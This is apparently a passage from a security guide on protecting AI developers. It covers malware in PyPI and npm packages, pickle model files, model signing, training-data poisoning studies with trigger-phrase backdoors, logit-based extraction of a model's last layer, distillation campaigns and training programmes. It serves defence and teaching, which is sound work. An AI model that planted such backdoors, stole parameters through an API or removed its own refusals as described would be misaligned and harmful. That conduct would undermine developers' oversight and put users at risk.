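LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages.

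LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes malicious code in two releases of its software. In version 1.82.7, the code was in the file that runs LiteLLM's gateway. Version 1.82.8 added a second malicious file, of a type that Python processes every time it starts, so the malware could run even if no program used LiteLLM. The malware searched the machine for cloud credentials, login keys and database passwords, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own.

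PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its automated build process. Attackers had compromised the scanner and used it to get LiteLLM's publishing credentials. They uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI and left the public source code untouched, so reviewing that code would not have revealed the attack.

A mistake in the malware led to its discovery. According to the security company Integrity360, the malware kept launching copies of itself until it crashed a machine at FutureSearch, where researchers identified it 69 minutes after the first upload. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) credits Callum McMahon with reporting it to PyPI after he used Claude to help confirm his finding.

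LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI quarantined the packages, and because McMahon could still download a malicious copy during his investigation, which began after LiteLLM's 40 minutes would have ended. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads. A lower count of 46,996, which Willison also reports, covers only 46 minutes.

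PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations automatically took the newest version. It recommends lock files, which record the exact version and hash of every package a project uses, and a "cooldown", a setting that blocks packages published in the last few days. Either would have protected most users from this attack. But a three-day cooldown would not have stopped the SolarWinds backdoor, which went unnoticed for months. A cooldown can also delay urgent security fixes unless the team makes exceptions for them.

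In May, the same group, TeamPCP, reached OpenAI through TanStack, a popular collection of web-programming tools. Mint's *OpenAI says no user data stolen after supply-chain hackers accessed employee devices* reports that attackers published 84 malicious versions across 42 packages. The malware got onto two OpenAI employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories, according to The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026). Those repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company had to replace them. OpenAI said the attackers had not compromised customer data, production systems or intellectual property.

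PyPI advises projects to replace long-lived publishing tokens with ones that expire quickly, which makes a stolen token much less useful. But short-lived tokens would not have protected TanStack. Attackers tampered with a cache that its build system trusted and, according to TanStack, used its own build pipeline to steal the publishing token as soon as it was created.

States also use this route. *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Microsoft linked a June attack on Mastra, an open-source framework for AI software, to a North Korean group.

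### Model files that run code

PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build neural networks, has traditionally saved models with a Python tool called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. One of those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can therefore add a command that copies a user's credentials as soon as they open the file. The model may then load and work normally.

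Safer formats leave the instructions out. A safetensors file, for example, contains a short index of the name, size and position of each grid of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, which the loading program only has to read. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's own loader has also blocked most functions by default. But a flaw in earlier versions let a malicious file run code even when users had turned this restriction on.

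A safe weights file can still come with unsafe code, because some models need their own Python code to run and the download may include it. A security team should review the whole download, or at least forbid the option that runs the extra code automatically.

If researchers need a model that exists only as a pickle file, they can open it on a separate machine with no credentials or network connection, convert it to safetensors, and bring in only the converted copy. An ordinary container does not isolate the file well enough, because security researchers have found flaws that let code escape from containers. The process will be familiar to anyone who has handled suspicious email attachments, but it protects only the computer. A model trained to misbehave will still misbehave after conversion.

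### What a signature proves

The current standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presented it. The signing software hashes every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The publisher then signs the manifest. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature to detect a changed or missing file, even if the weights are split into hundreds of pieces.

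Nvidia says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025. OpenSSF says it has also built OMS into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. Google and Nvidia staff helped write the specification, so these adoptions don't show how far OMS has spread beyond its creators.

A valid signature proves that the files haven't changed since someone with the right key signed them, but not that the model is safe or that its publisher knew what was in the training data. OpenSSF notes that nothing on the public model sites shows whether an uploaded model matches what its makers intended during training.

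Software has a similar problem with provenance records, which describe where and how a package was built. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of a programming tool, all with valid provenance. A malicious package can have an accurate provenance record if the attacker controls the build process.

A developer also needs an inventory of what went into each model. In ralphbean's *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a post on the project's issue tracker, the author separates three kinds of record:

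- A signature shows who vouched for the model and whether it has changed.
- A provenance record describes how someone built it.
- A bill of materials lists its components, including training datasets, software and any earlier model it came from.

The bill of materials is especially useful after an attack. Some users had LiteLLM only because another package had installed it automatically. A complete inventory would have let their security teams find the affected machines with one search. Similarly, if a dataset turns out to be poisoned, an inventory can show which models used it.

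### Chips and other components

The SL5 draft's approach to hardware is similar to a defence contractor's. It calls for lists of approved manufacturers, more than one supplier where possible, and security requirements that suppliers pass on to their own subcontractors. It also recommends inspecting hardware for counterfeits with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Attestation adds a check that a device is running approved firmware.

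A backdoor in the chip's design is harder to find, because the chip could come from the genuine manufacturer with its packaging intact. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can alter a chip during manufacture could bypass every other protection. They suggest the American government's Trusted Foundry programme for some components, but private companies can use it only for government contracts. Most developers will have to rely on the chip maker's own security, and a purchasing specialist can help by adding a right to inspect that security to the contract.

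### How a few documents can poison a model

Poisoning works because a language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. If an attacker plants enough training documents in which an unusual phrase comes before the same kind of output, the model may learn to connect the two, which gives the attacker a backdoor without changing any code.

An October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents were enough to poison a model with 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando et al., *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a model of that size would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study.

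The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received half or double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

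The researchers then gave the models new text, with and without the trigger, and measured how random the output was. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with the models writing gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The number needed may stay nearly constant because clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to weaken what the model has learned about it.

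Smaller experiments gave similar results. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still mattered most.

The study leaves important questions open. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more useful attack might need more documents. The results also may not hold for frontier models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. The researchers didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

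An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text by timing edits well. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used public dataset, which is roughly 1,700 times the share that worked on the 13-billion-parameter model. The developer's filters might still remove the poisoned pages.

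### What later experiments add

Three papers from 2026 mostly extend this work rather than repeat it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested poison planted in public discussions to make models favour one name or organisation over another. When 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned, a 65-million-parameter model chose the attacker's preferred option 73.9% of the time, against 55.3% for a clean model. Later training to follow instructions removed much of the effect. About 40% of it remained in the smallest model, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. This suggests that larger models may recover better from some kinds of poison, although all of these models were far smaller than frontier models.

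*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests more directly whether a backdoor survives further training. The backdoor made models produce an attacker's payload during tasks such as command-line work. In one difficult test, a model with 600 million parameters did so 3.1% of the time before further training and 1.3% after three more stages. The uncertainty ranges for both figures start at zero, so this is weak evidence that the backdoor survived at that size. The poisoning rate was 0.1%, about 600 times the rate for the largest models in the 2025 study. Without the trigger, the fully trained models almost never produced the payload, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor.

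*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) trained models of four sizes on data mixed with gibberish or text that switched languages. Its scaling results measure performance on clean text, so they apply more to general damage than to hidden triggers.

The evidence so far justifies protecting data sources, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages could give a finished frontier model a dangerous backdoor.

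### Why inspection can't settle whether data is harmful

A programmer can usually work out what a line of code does by reading it, but a training document's effect depends on the rest of the data and on how the developer trains the model. Even a reviewer who reads every word may not be able to predict that effect.

Training datasets are also far too large for people to read. Suppose a trillion-parameter model trains on 20 trillion tokens, or 20 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, and 250 of those documents are poisoned. A reviewer who checked a million random documents would have about a 1% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. Checking that many at a minute each would take more than eight years of full-time work.

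Automated filters can scan all the data, but they catch only what they are designed to look for. They could easily catch the random text in the 2025 study. But Souly and colleagues also cite research by Bouaziz and others in which a model learned a secret response that never appeared in its training data, so a filter that searched for the response would find nothing.

A hash check only shows whether a file has changed. If an attacker edits a web page before the developer collects it, the developer computes the hash from the poisoned version and every later check passes. Hashes do prevent someone from swapping the file unnoticed afterwards, and they help investigators identify which version a model used.

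### What the SL5 draft concedes

The SL5 draft requires a holding area for incoming data that is physically separate from internal systems. The area receives prompts, code, images and configuration files as well as training data, and nothing leaves until it passes screening. Screening should be strictest for the riskiest material, such as training data and code for critical infrastructure.

Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection an "open research problem". They also require human review, but people examine only the data that the automated system has flagged or couldn't process, so a well-hidden document that passes the automated check may never reach a reviewer.

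Stricter screening would overwhelm the reviewers. If the system wrongly flagged one document in a thousand, the 20-billion-document training set would produce 20 million false alarms. Reviewing them at a minute each would take nearly 170 years of work. The draft therefore lets developers review only a sample of the flagged data.

### Which skills carry over

Application-security engineers can start with the code and model files. They know how to lock down dependencies, restrict what build systems can reach, protect signing keys and replace every exposed credential after an attack. At an AI developer, they also need to apply these practices to research code that nobody expected to keep, because a researcher who installs a package for a short experiment can expose the same credentials as a production engineer.

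People who manage supplier risk are used to asking where a product came from and who could have changed it. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) recommends that organisations apply this approach, which it calls "Know Your Supplier", to AI data. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) includes questions for data suppliers, such as where they get their training data and how they check its quality. A good answer would name the original sources and the subcontractors, and explain who can edit the data before delivery. There may be no supplier to ask about data scraped from the web.

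*Development-time threats*, from the application-security non-profit OWASP, recommends adding training data and model parameters to an organisation's existing security programme. Such a programme covers access, encryption and staff screening. Judging the data itself requires learning how developers collect, filter and mix it, and working with the researchers who do this.

One useful joint project is to plant harmless trigger documents in a copy of the incoming data and count how many the filters catch. The team can then train a small model on what gets through and see whether it learns the trigger. These tests can show which filters to fix before the next large training run, though a good result wouldn't rule out subtler attacks.

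## Model extraction and distillation

A customer can copy part of a model through its public API without breaking into anything. They send questions and use the answers to work out how the model is built or to train another one. Controls on the weight files don't detect this because nobody opens the files. Network controls don't help much either, because the developer sells these answers and intends them to leave through the API.

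The amount of data is also small. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models in 45 days. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they totaled about 115 GB of text, or an average of 0.24 Mb/s. A 1 Mb/s limit would delay the theft of a trillion-parameter model's 16-bit weights by six months, but it would not slow the collection of these answers.

An attacker copying a model this way may want its exact parameters, facts about its architecture, or its behaviour. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about whether extraction was feasible. Feasibility depends on which of these the attacker wants. Attackers can recover all the parameters of a very simple model, but published attacks on commercial language models have recovered only a small part of the parameters. Imitating some of a model's behaviour is much easier.

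### Recovering a simple model exactly

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *b*

An attacker who sends zeros for all three inputs gets back *b*. If *b* is 5 and the inputs 1, 0, 0 return 7, then *w*₁ must be 2. Two more queries give the other weights. If the lender rejects such inputs, the scores of four sufficiently different applicants still provide four equations for the four unknowns. Extracting a linear model with *n* inputs takes *n* + 1 queries. Rounding the scores makes the result less precise but does not prevent the attack.

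Language models are much harder to solve because they have many layers with non-linear steps between them, so the answers no longer give simple equations for all the weights. The last layer is usually an exception because it is linear.

### How output scores reveal the hidden width

After a language model has processed some text, it holds a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list, *h*, is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a large grid of weights, the projection matrix, to give every token in the vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. These scores are called logits. If *W* is the matrix and *s* is the hidden state, the scores are:

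*z* = *Ws* = *s*₁ × (column 1 of *W*) + … + *s*ₕ × (column *h* of *W*)

So every list of scores is a mixture of the same *h* columns. For example, a tiny model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden width of two returns five scores each time, but all its outputs lie on a plane in five-dimensional space. Once an attacker has two outputs that point in different directions, every later output is a mixture of those two, so the attacker learns that the width is two without seeing the hidden state.

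For a real model, the attacker collects more outputs than the model's likely width and puts them in a table. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, measures how much each independent direction contributes. The values drop sharply after the *h*-th because the rest reflect only rounding error.

The same calculation recovers the matrix *W* except for an unknown invertible factor *G*, because replacing *W* with *WG* and *s* with *G*⁻¹*s* gives identical scores. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how to narrow down *G*. Many models rescale the hidden state so that it lies on a sphere, which puts the scores on an ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown.

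Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this approach against commercial models. They extracted the whole projection matrix of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20, up to the ambiguity just described, and found hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

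OpenAI's API showed only the few highest token scores, but it let customers raise any token's score. An attacker could use this to reveal the hidden scores a few at a time. OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In a trillion-parameter model with a hidden width of 16,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the projection matrix would hold 1.6 billion parameters, or 0.16% of the total. A competitor who extracted this matrix would learn something about the design but couldn't run the model. The 2024 result matters mainly because it shows that an ordinary product feature can leak exact parameters.

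### Training a model on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer writes prompts covering a skill, such as fixing bugs, and sends them to a strong "teacher" model. The developer then trains a weaker "student" model to predict the teacher's answers, one token at a time. The teacher can also create practice tasks or grade the student's attempts, which helps with reinforcement learning.

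Developers commonly and legitimately distil their own large models into cheaper ones for customers. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission, often through accounts opened under false names.

### The campaigns that developers reported in 2026

The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a June letter to two US senators.

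| Accused company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Basis for the accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
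| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched the company's product plans |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks | Anthropic said the operators had links to Alibaba and its Qwen lab |

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in the three February attributions, and that industry partners had seen the same actors in some cases. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

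According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Such explanations are more useful for training than answers alone. DeepSeek also had Claude write acceptable replies to questions about subjects like dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer away from those subjects.

By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Other developers have reported less detail. In one case, Google counted 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI told members of Congress in February that it had evidence of continuing attempts by DeepSeek. OpenAI later said it had disrupted an effort to extract its models'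 protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI made similar accusations against the four companies in the table, as well as StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). CyberInsider reports that the agencies date the activity to at least late 2024 and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. According to CyberScoop, the agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

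### What the accused say

Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's letter, according to Euronext. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, cites Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back.

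The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Chinese officials took a similar position when they met US Commerce Department staff in July. The officials defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual-property theft, but they made no firm commitments.

Critics also point out that American developers trained their models on other people's work without asking. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for allegedly copying song lyrics to train Claude, and Anthropic argues that this was fair use. Whether a developer was wrong to scrape lyrics has no bearing on whether a competitor opened thousands of false accounts, but the criticism does weaken any argument that training on someone else's output is theft by definition.

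### How much is documented

Public records show that Chinese organisations train models on American models' output. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that the practice had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. Those documents don't show that the named companies used fraudulent accounts.

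The evidence for the fraudulent accounts is mostly in developers' private logs. Anthropic described the kinds of evidence it had but didn't publish data that would let outsiders check its attributions. The government advisory is further evidence, although the agencies may have relied partly on the same companies' information. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the accused companies and supports the chip export controls that it says distillation undermines.

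The White House's accusation about Kimi K3 has less public support. In July, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, but he gave no details of how the government knew (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does mention one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models. Even if Moonshot was responsible, that case wouldn't show how much of K3's ability came from Fable.

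Nobody has published a good measurement of how much these campaigns helped. Anthropic says Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but its February account doesn't compare a model trained on Claude's answers with the same model trained without them. Kratsios conceded in an April memorandum that the copies don't match the originals' full performance, according to The Signal's *US warns of ‘industrial-scale’ efforts by China to extract AI technology* (2026).

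The amount of data suggests that distillation plays a limited role. At 1,000 tokens each, 28.8 million answers contain about 29 billion tokens, or 0.14% of a 20-trillion-token training set. That is far too little to replace pretraining, which gives a model its basic abilities, but plenty for the later stages that refine particular skills. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, likewise told VOA that measures against distillation affect the later training of intermediate releases, while limits on computing power affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

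Some indirect evidence suggests that the copied answers matter. A person familiar with Z.AI told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay its GLM-5.5 model. This claim comes from one anonymous source, and new American limits on overseas computing threaten to delay the model further. It is reasonable to conclude that distillation can transfer selected skills and save time, but not that it can reproduce a frontier model.

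### Defences and what they cost honest users

| Defence | What it makes harder | Cost to honest users | Experience it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding token scores | Finding the hidden width and last layer | Programmers lose a way to measure the model's confidence | API security, plus machine learning to decide which outputs leak |
| Hiding the model's reasoning | Collecting worked solutions | It is harder to find out why an answer is wrong | Machine learning |
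| Rate limits | Bulk collection through one account | Busy customers reach the limit | API security |
| Identity checks | Opening accounts under false names | Delays, less privacy, and trouble for people without the right documents | Fraud analysis |
| Linking coordinated accounts | Spreading a campaign across many accounts | Wrongful suspensions, longer storage of customer data | Fraud analysis, plus machine learning to interpret the prompts |
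| Altering the outputs | Training a good student on the answers | Worse answers for anyone wrongly suspected | Machine learning |

Per-account rate limits would hardly have slowed the Alibaba campaign. Anthropic counted almost 25,000 accounts, so each averaged about 1,150 exchanges, or 26 a day. A programmer could easily make that many requests in a morning, and a limit low enough to stop the campaign would drive away ordinary customers.

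Identity checks make each account more expensive to obtain, but a distiller can buy access from a reseller. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies it accuses of distillation used proxy services that hold many accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters used most often, so honest students, researchers and small companies face the extra checks too.

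Fraud analysts are used to linking accounts, but one distillation campaign may use many routes. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that distillers sent requests through developers' own APIs, cloud companies, resellers and grey-market proxies, and switched automatically when one route stopped working. An analyst who sees only one route may miss most of a campaign. Bank investigators face the same problem when a criminal moves money through several banks. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to detect distillation.

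Once an analyst has found a group of related accounts, interpreting their prompts takes machine-learning judgement. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. Telling a training set from a software company's shared template requires judging whether the prompts cover a skill systematically and whether the answers would make good training data. A sudden move to a new model is weaker evidence, because honest customers also upgrade quickly.

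Removing token scores from a model's output makes the attack on the last layer more expensive but doesn't rule it out. Carlini and colleagues describe a version that works out the scores using only the feature that lets customers raise a token's score, though it takes more queries. Removing the scores doesn't stop distillation either, which needs only ordinary text. Adding random noise to the scores blurs the drop that reveals the hidden width, but an attacker may be able to average the noise away by repeating each query. A security engineer can learn how this works by trying the attack on a small open-weight model and comparing the result with the width in the model's configuration file.

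In October, Anthropic introduced a feature called "preserved thinking", which stops users from changing earlier parts of a conversation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes it as a way to make the model's reasoning harder to extract. The feature could inconvenience programmers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons, such as removing a mistake or shortening a long exchange.

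Altering the answers is the least settled defence. Anthropic says it is developing ways to make outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. These aims conflict because a clear explanation helps both a person and a student model. According to the government advisory, distillers also test whether a developer has changed a model's behaviour to hinder them. Before using such a defence, a developer could train one small model on normal answers and another on altered ones, then compare their abilities. It should also ask people to rate both sets of answers without telling them which is which.

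### The White House memorandum and the bills in Congress

On 23 April 2026, Kratsios sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, Kratsios claimed that foreign organisations, mainly in China, were using coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract American models' capabilities. Newsday reports that the administration promised to work with American AI companies to identify this activity. The memorandum names no company, and commentators at Lawfare doubted that it would worry Chinese developers.

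Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April with John Moolenaar, the chair of the House committee on China. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, says it would require an assessment of foreign extraction attacks and a public list of those responsible. It would also authorise sanctions against them and let the government put them on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed foreign companies.

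The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 after a session on 22 April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. It appears not to have become law since. On 15 November, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass it, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. By mid-October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, according to Zhou, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened in July to do so.

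Supporters say the bill fills a gap. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), an American think tank, argues that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets probably can't stop large, state-linked campaigns. But it criticises the bill for defining extraction too broadly and relying heavily on violations of terms of service. Companies write those terms, so a developer could influence what counts as an attack by changing them.

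Congress has two related bills. In August, Senator Bill Hagerty introduced the BLADE Act, which also targets distillation by Chinese companies, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026). The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced in the House on 22 October, would have NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that the House bill went to the science committee.

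A shared definition would help security teams, who currently have to decide for themselves when heavy use counts as distillation. Sanctions would make mistakes in that judgement more serious. Today, a company wrongly linked to a campaign may lose its account, but under Huizenga's bill the same mistake could help put it on a public list of attackers. Analysts should therefore keep the records behind each attribution in a form that an outside investigator can check.

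## Courses and fellowships for security professionals

Security professionals who want to learn about AI before changing jobs can take one of several programmes lasting from one week to four months. Most accept people with no background in machine learning. The AI Security Bootcamp's Singapore course and the Systems Security track at MATS come closest to the work of protecting an AI developer. Anthropic's security fellowship pays the most but mainly covers other work. No organiser appears to have published evidence that its programme leads people to enter the field who wouldn't have done so anyway.

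### AI Security Bootcamp

Pranav Gade, a research engineer at the AI company Conjecture, created AI Security Bootcamp to connect AI safety with security. It has run two very different courses.

The first course ran in London from 4 to 29 August 2025 and taught security to AI researchers and engineers. Applicants needed a working knowledge of machine learning but could be beginners in security. Participants learned about cryptography and networks, then how to secure accelerators and suppliers, and finally how attackers poison datasets or extract models. They spent most of the time on programming exercises in pairs. In the last week, each participant worked with a mentor on a project, such as building a defence or reproducing a major cyberattack in a controlled environment. The course covered participants' expenses, with support from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

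The Singapore course, from 20 to 26 April 2026, taught AI to security staff instead. It had 10 to 12 places for people with at least five years of hands-on security experience, and the organisers sent participants introductory material on machine learning beforehand. Applicants filled in a form, did a short work exercise and had a 30-minute interview. The organisers paid for teaching and accommodation and helped some participants with travel.

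*AI Safety x Cybersecurity Meetup*, the announcement of a public event during that week, lists participants from Meta, Microsoft, LinkedIn, IBM and Niantic, and PhD researchers from Cambridge and UC Berkeley. The organisers therefore attracted the experienced professionals they wanted, though they may have applied the five-year rule flexibly.

Teaching security in four weeks and AI in one fits 80,000 Hours' view that the AI half is quicker to learn. This is weak evidence, though, because people with senior jobs can rarely take a month off, however much they need to learn.

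The seven days in Singapore differed a lot in how useful they would be to someone protecting a developer:

| Day | Planned subjects | Use in protecting a developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Present and future threats, including model theft, backdoors and misaligned models | High |
| 2 | Fooling image models, backdoors, model extraction, watermarks (hidden marks in a model's output), data security | Mixed: image attacks and watermarks matter little |
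| 3 | Jailbreaks, malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, filters, editing a model to remove its refusals | Low for guarding weights, high for testing misuse |
| 4 | Flaws in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, isolating accelerators, confidential computing, sandbox design | High |
| 5 | RAND's report on model weights, verifying outputs, detecting copies of a model that run outside its developer's control | High |
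| 6 | Data-centre power, networks and physical security, threats to machine-learning software and hardware, staff security | High |
| 7 | Restraining misaligned models, hardware supply chains, checking compliance with treaties | Mixed: treaties are a separate field |

Four of the seven days are directly relevant to the job. Day 3 is the easiest to skip, although it also covers the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools and data. Anyone who sets permissions for a developer's own AI agents will need to understand these connections.

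Participants also practised on the same example AI system all week. They identified the threats to it on the first day, then attacked and defended it on later days. This is good preparation for joining an unfamiliar employer, where new engineers have to work out the risks themselves.

A week is too short to learn much of this in depth. Day 4 alone includes container escapes and confidential computing, and a hardware specialist could spend months on either. Networking is one of several subjects on Day 6, so participants probably won't learn to segment an accelerator cluster's back-end network. They can learn enough to ask sensible questions in an interview or a first meeting with a training team.

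AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* has a similar name but is closer to the London course. It is free, lasts two to six weeks and teaches security to people who may have no background in it, so an experienced security engineer would already know much of the material.

### Heron's research fellowship

The Heron AI Security Initiative offers a fellowship that people can combine with a job. According to *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, fellows work remotely for 8 to 30 hours a week over four months, in small teams with expert advisers. They can also use shared workspaces in London, Tel Aviv and San Francisco. Heron requires a strong background in cybersecurity or cryptography but no experience with AI. Nitzan Shulman, Heron's head of cybersecurity, was also the security lead for the Singapore bootcamp.

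Fellows get $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage of a project. If a project had four stages, a fellow would earn roughly $29 to $58 an hour working 8 hours a week, or $8 to $15 an hour working 30. The fellowship is therefore better suited to people who keep their jobs than to people who leave them. Heron also funds conference travel and awards prizes for the best papers.

Heron runs the fellowship with Apart Research, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers. Applicants rank three projects, describe their main specialty and say how many hours they can realistically work. A work sample is optional.

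*AI Security Fellowship*, another listing for the programme, gives three areas of research rather than individual projects:

- **AI infrastructure security** is the closest to protecting a developer, because it can cover the machines that hold model weights.
- **Adversarial model security** is about attempts to trick or manipulate a model.
- **Technical AI governance** covers tools for checking whether companies and countries follow rules on AI.

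Fellows could spend their four months on very different work, so applicants should read the descriptions before ranking projects. They should also confirm dates with Heron, because the two listings contain AI-generated text and give different deadlines for the same round, 27 December 2025 and 3 January 2026.

Heron promises publishable results, open-source prototypes or technical reports, but none from this round appears to be public yet. The teams work part-time and started in early 2026, so they may still be writing up their work.

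Apart also runs a part-time fellowship with Atlas Computing, which took applications until 31 May 2026. *Applications Open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* describes projects in formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software meets its specification. As AI makes code easier to write, the difficult part becomes stating exactly what the code should do. The subject is broader than protecting AI developers, but the same skills could help prove that programs approved to run on an accelerator can't leak the model weights stored there.

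### Anthropic's security fellowship

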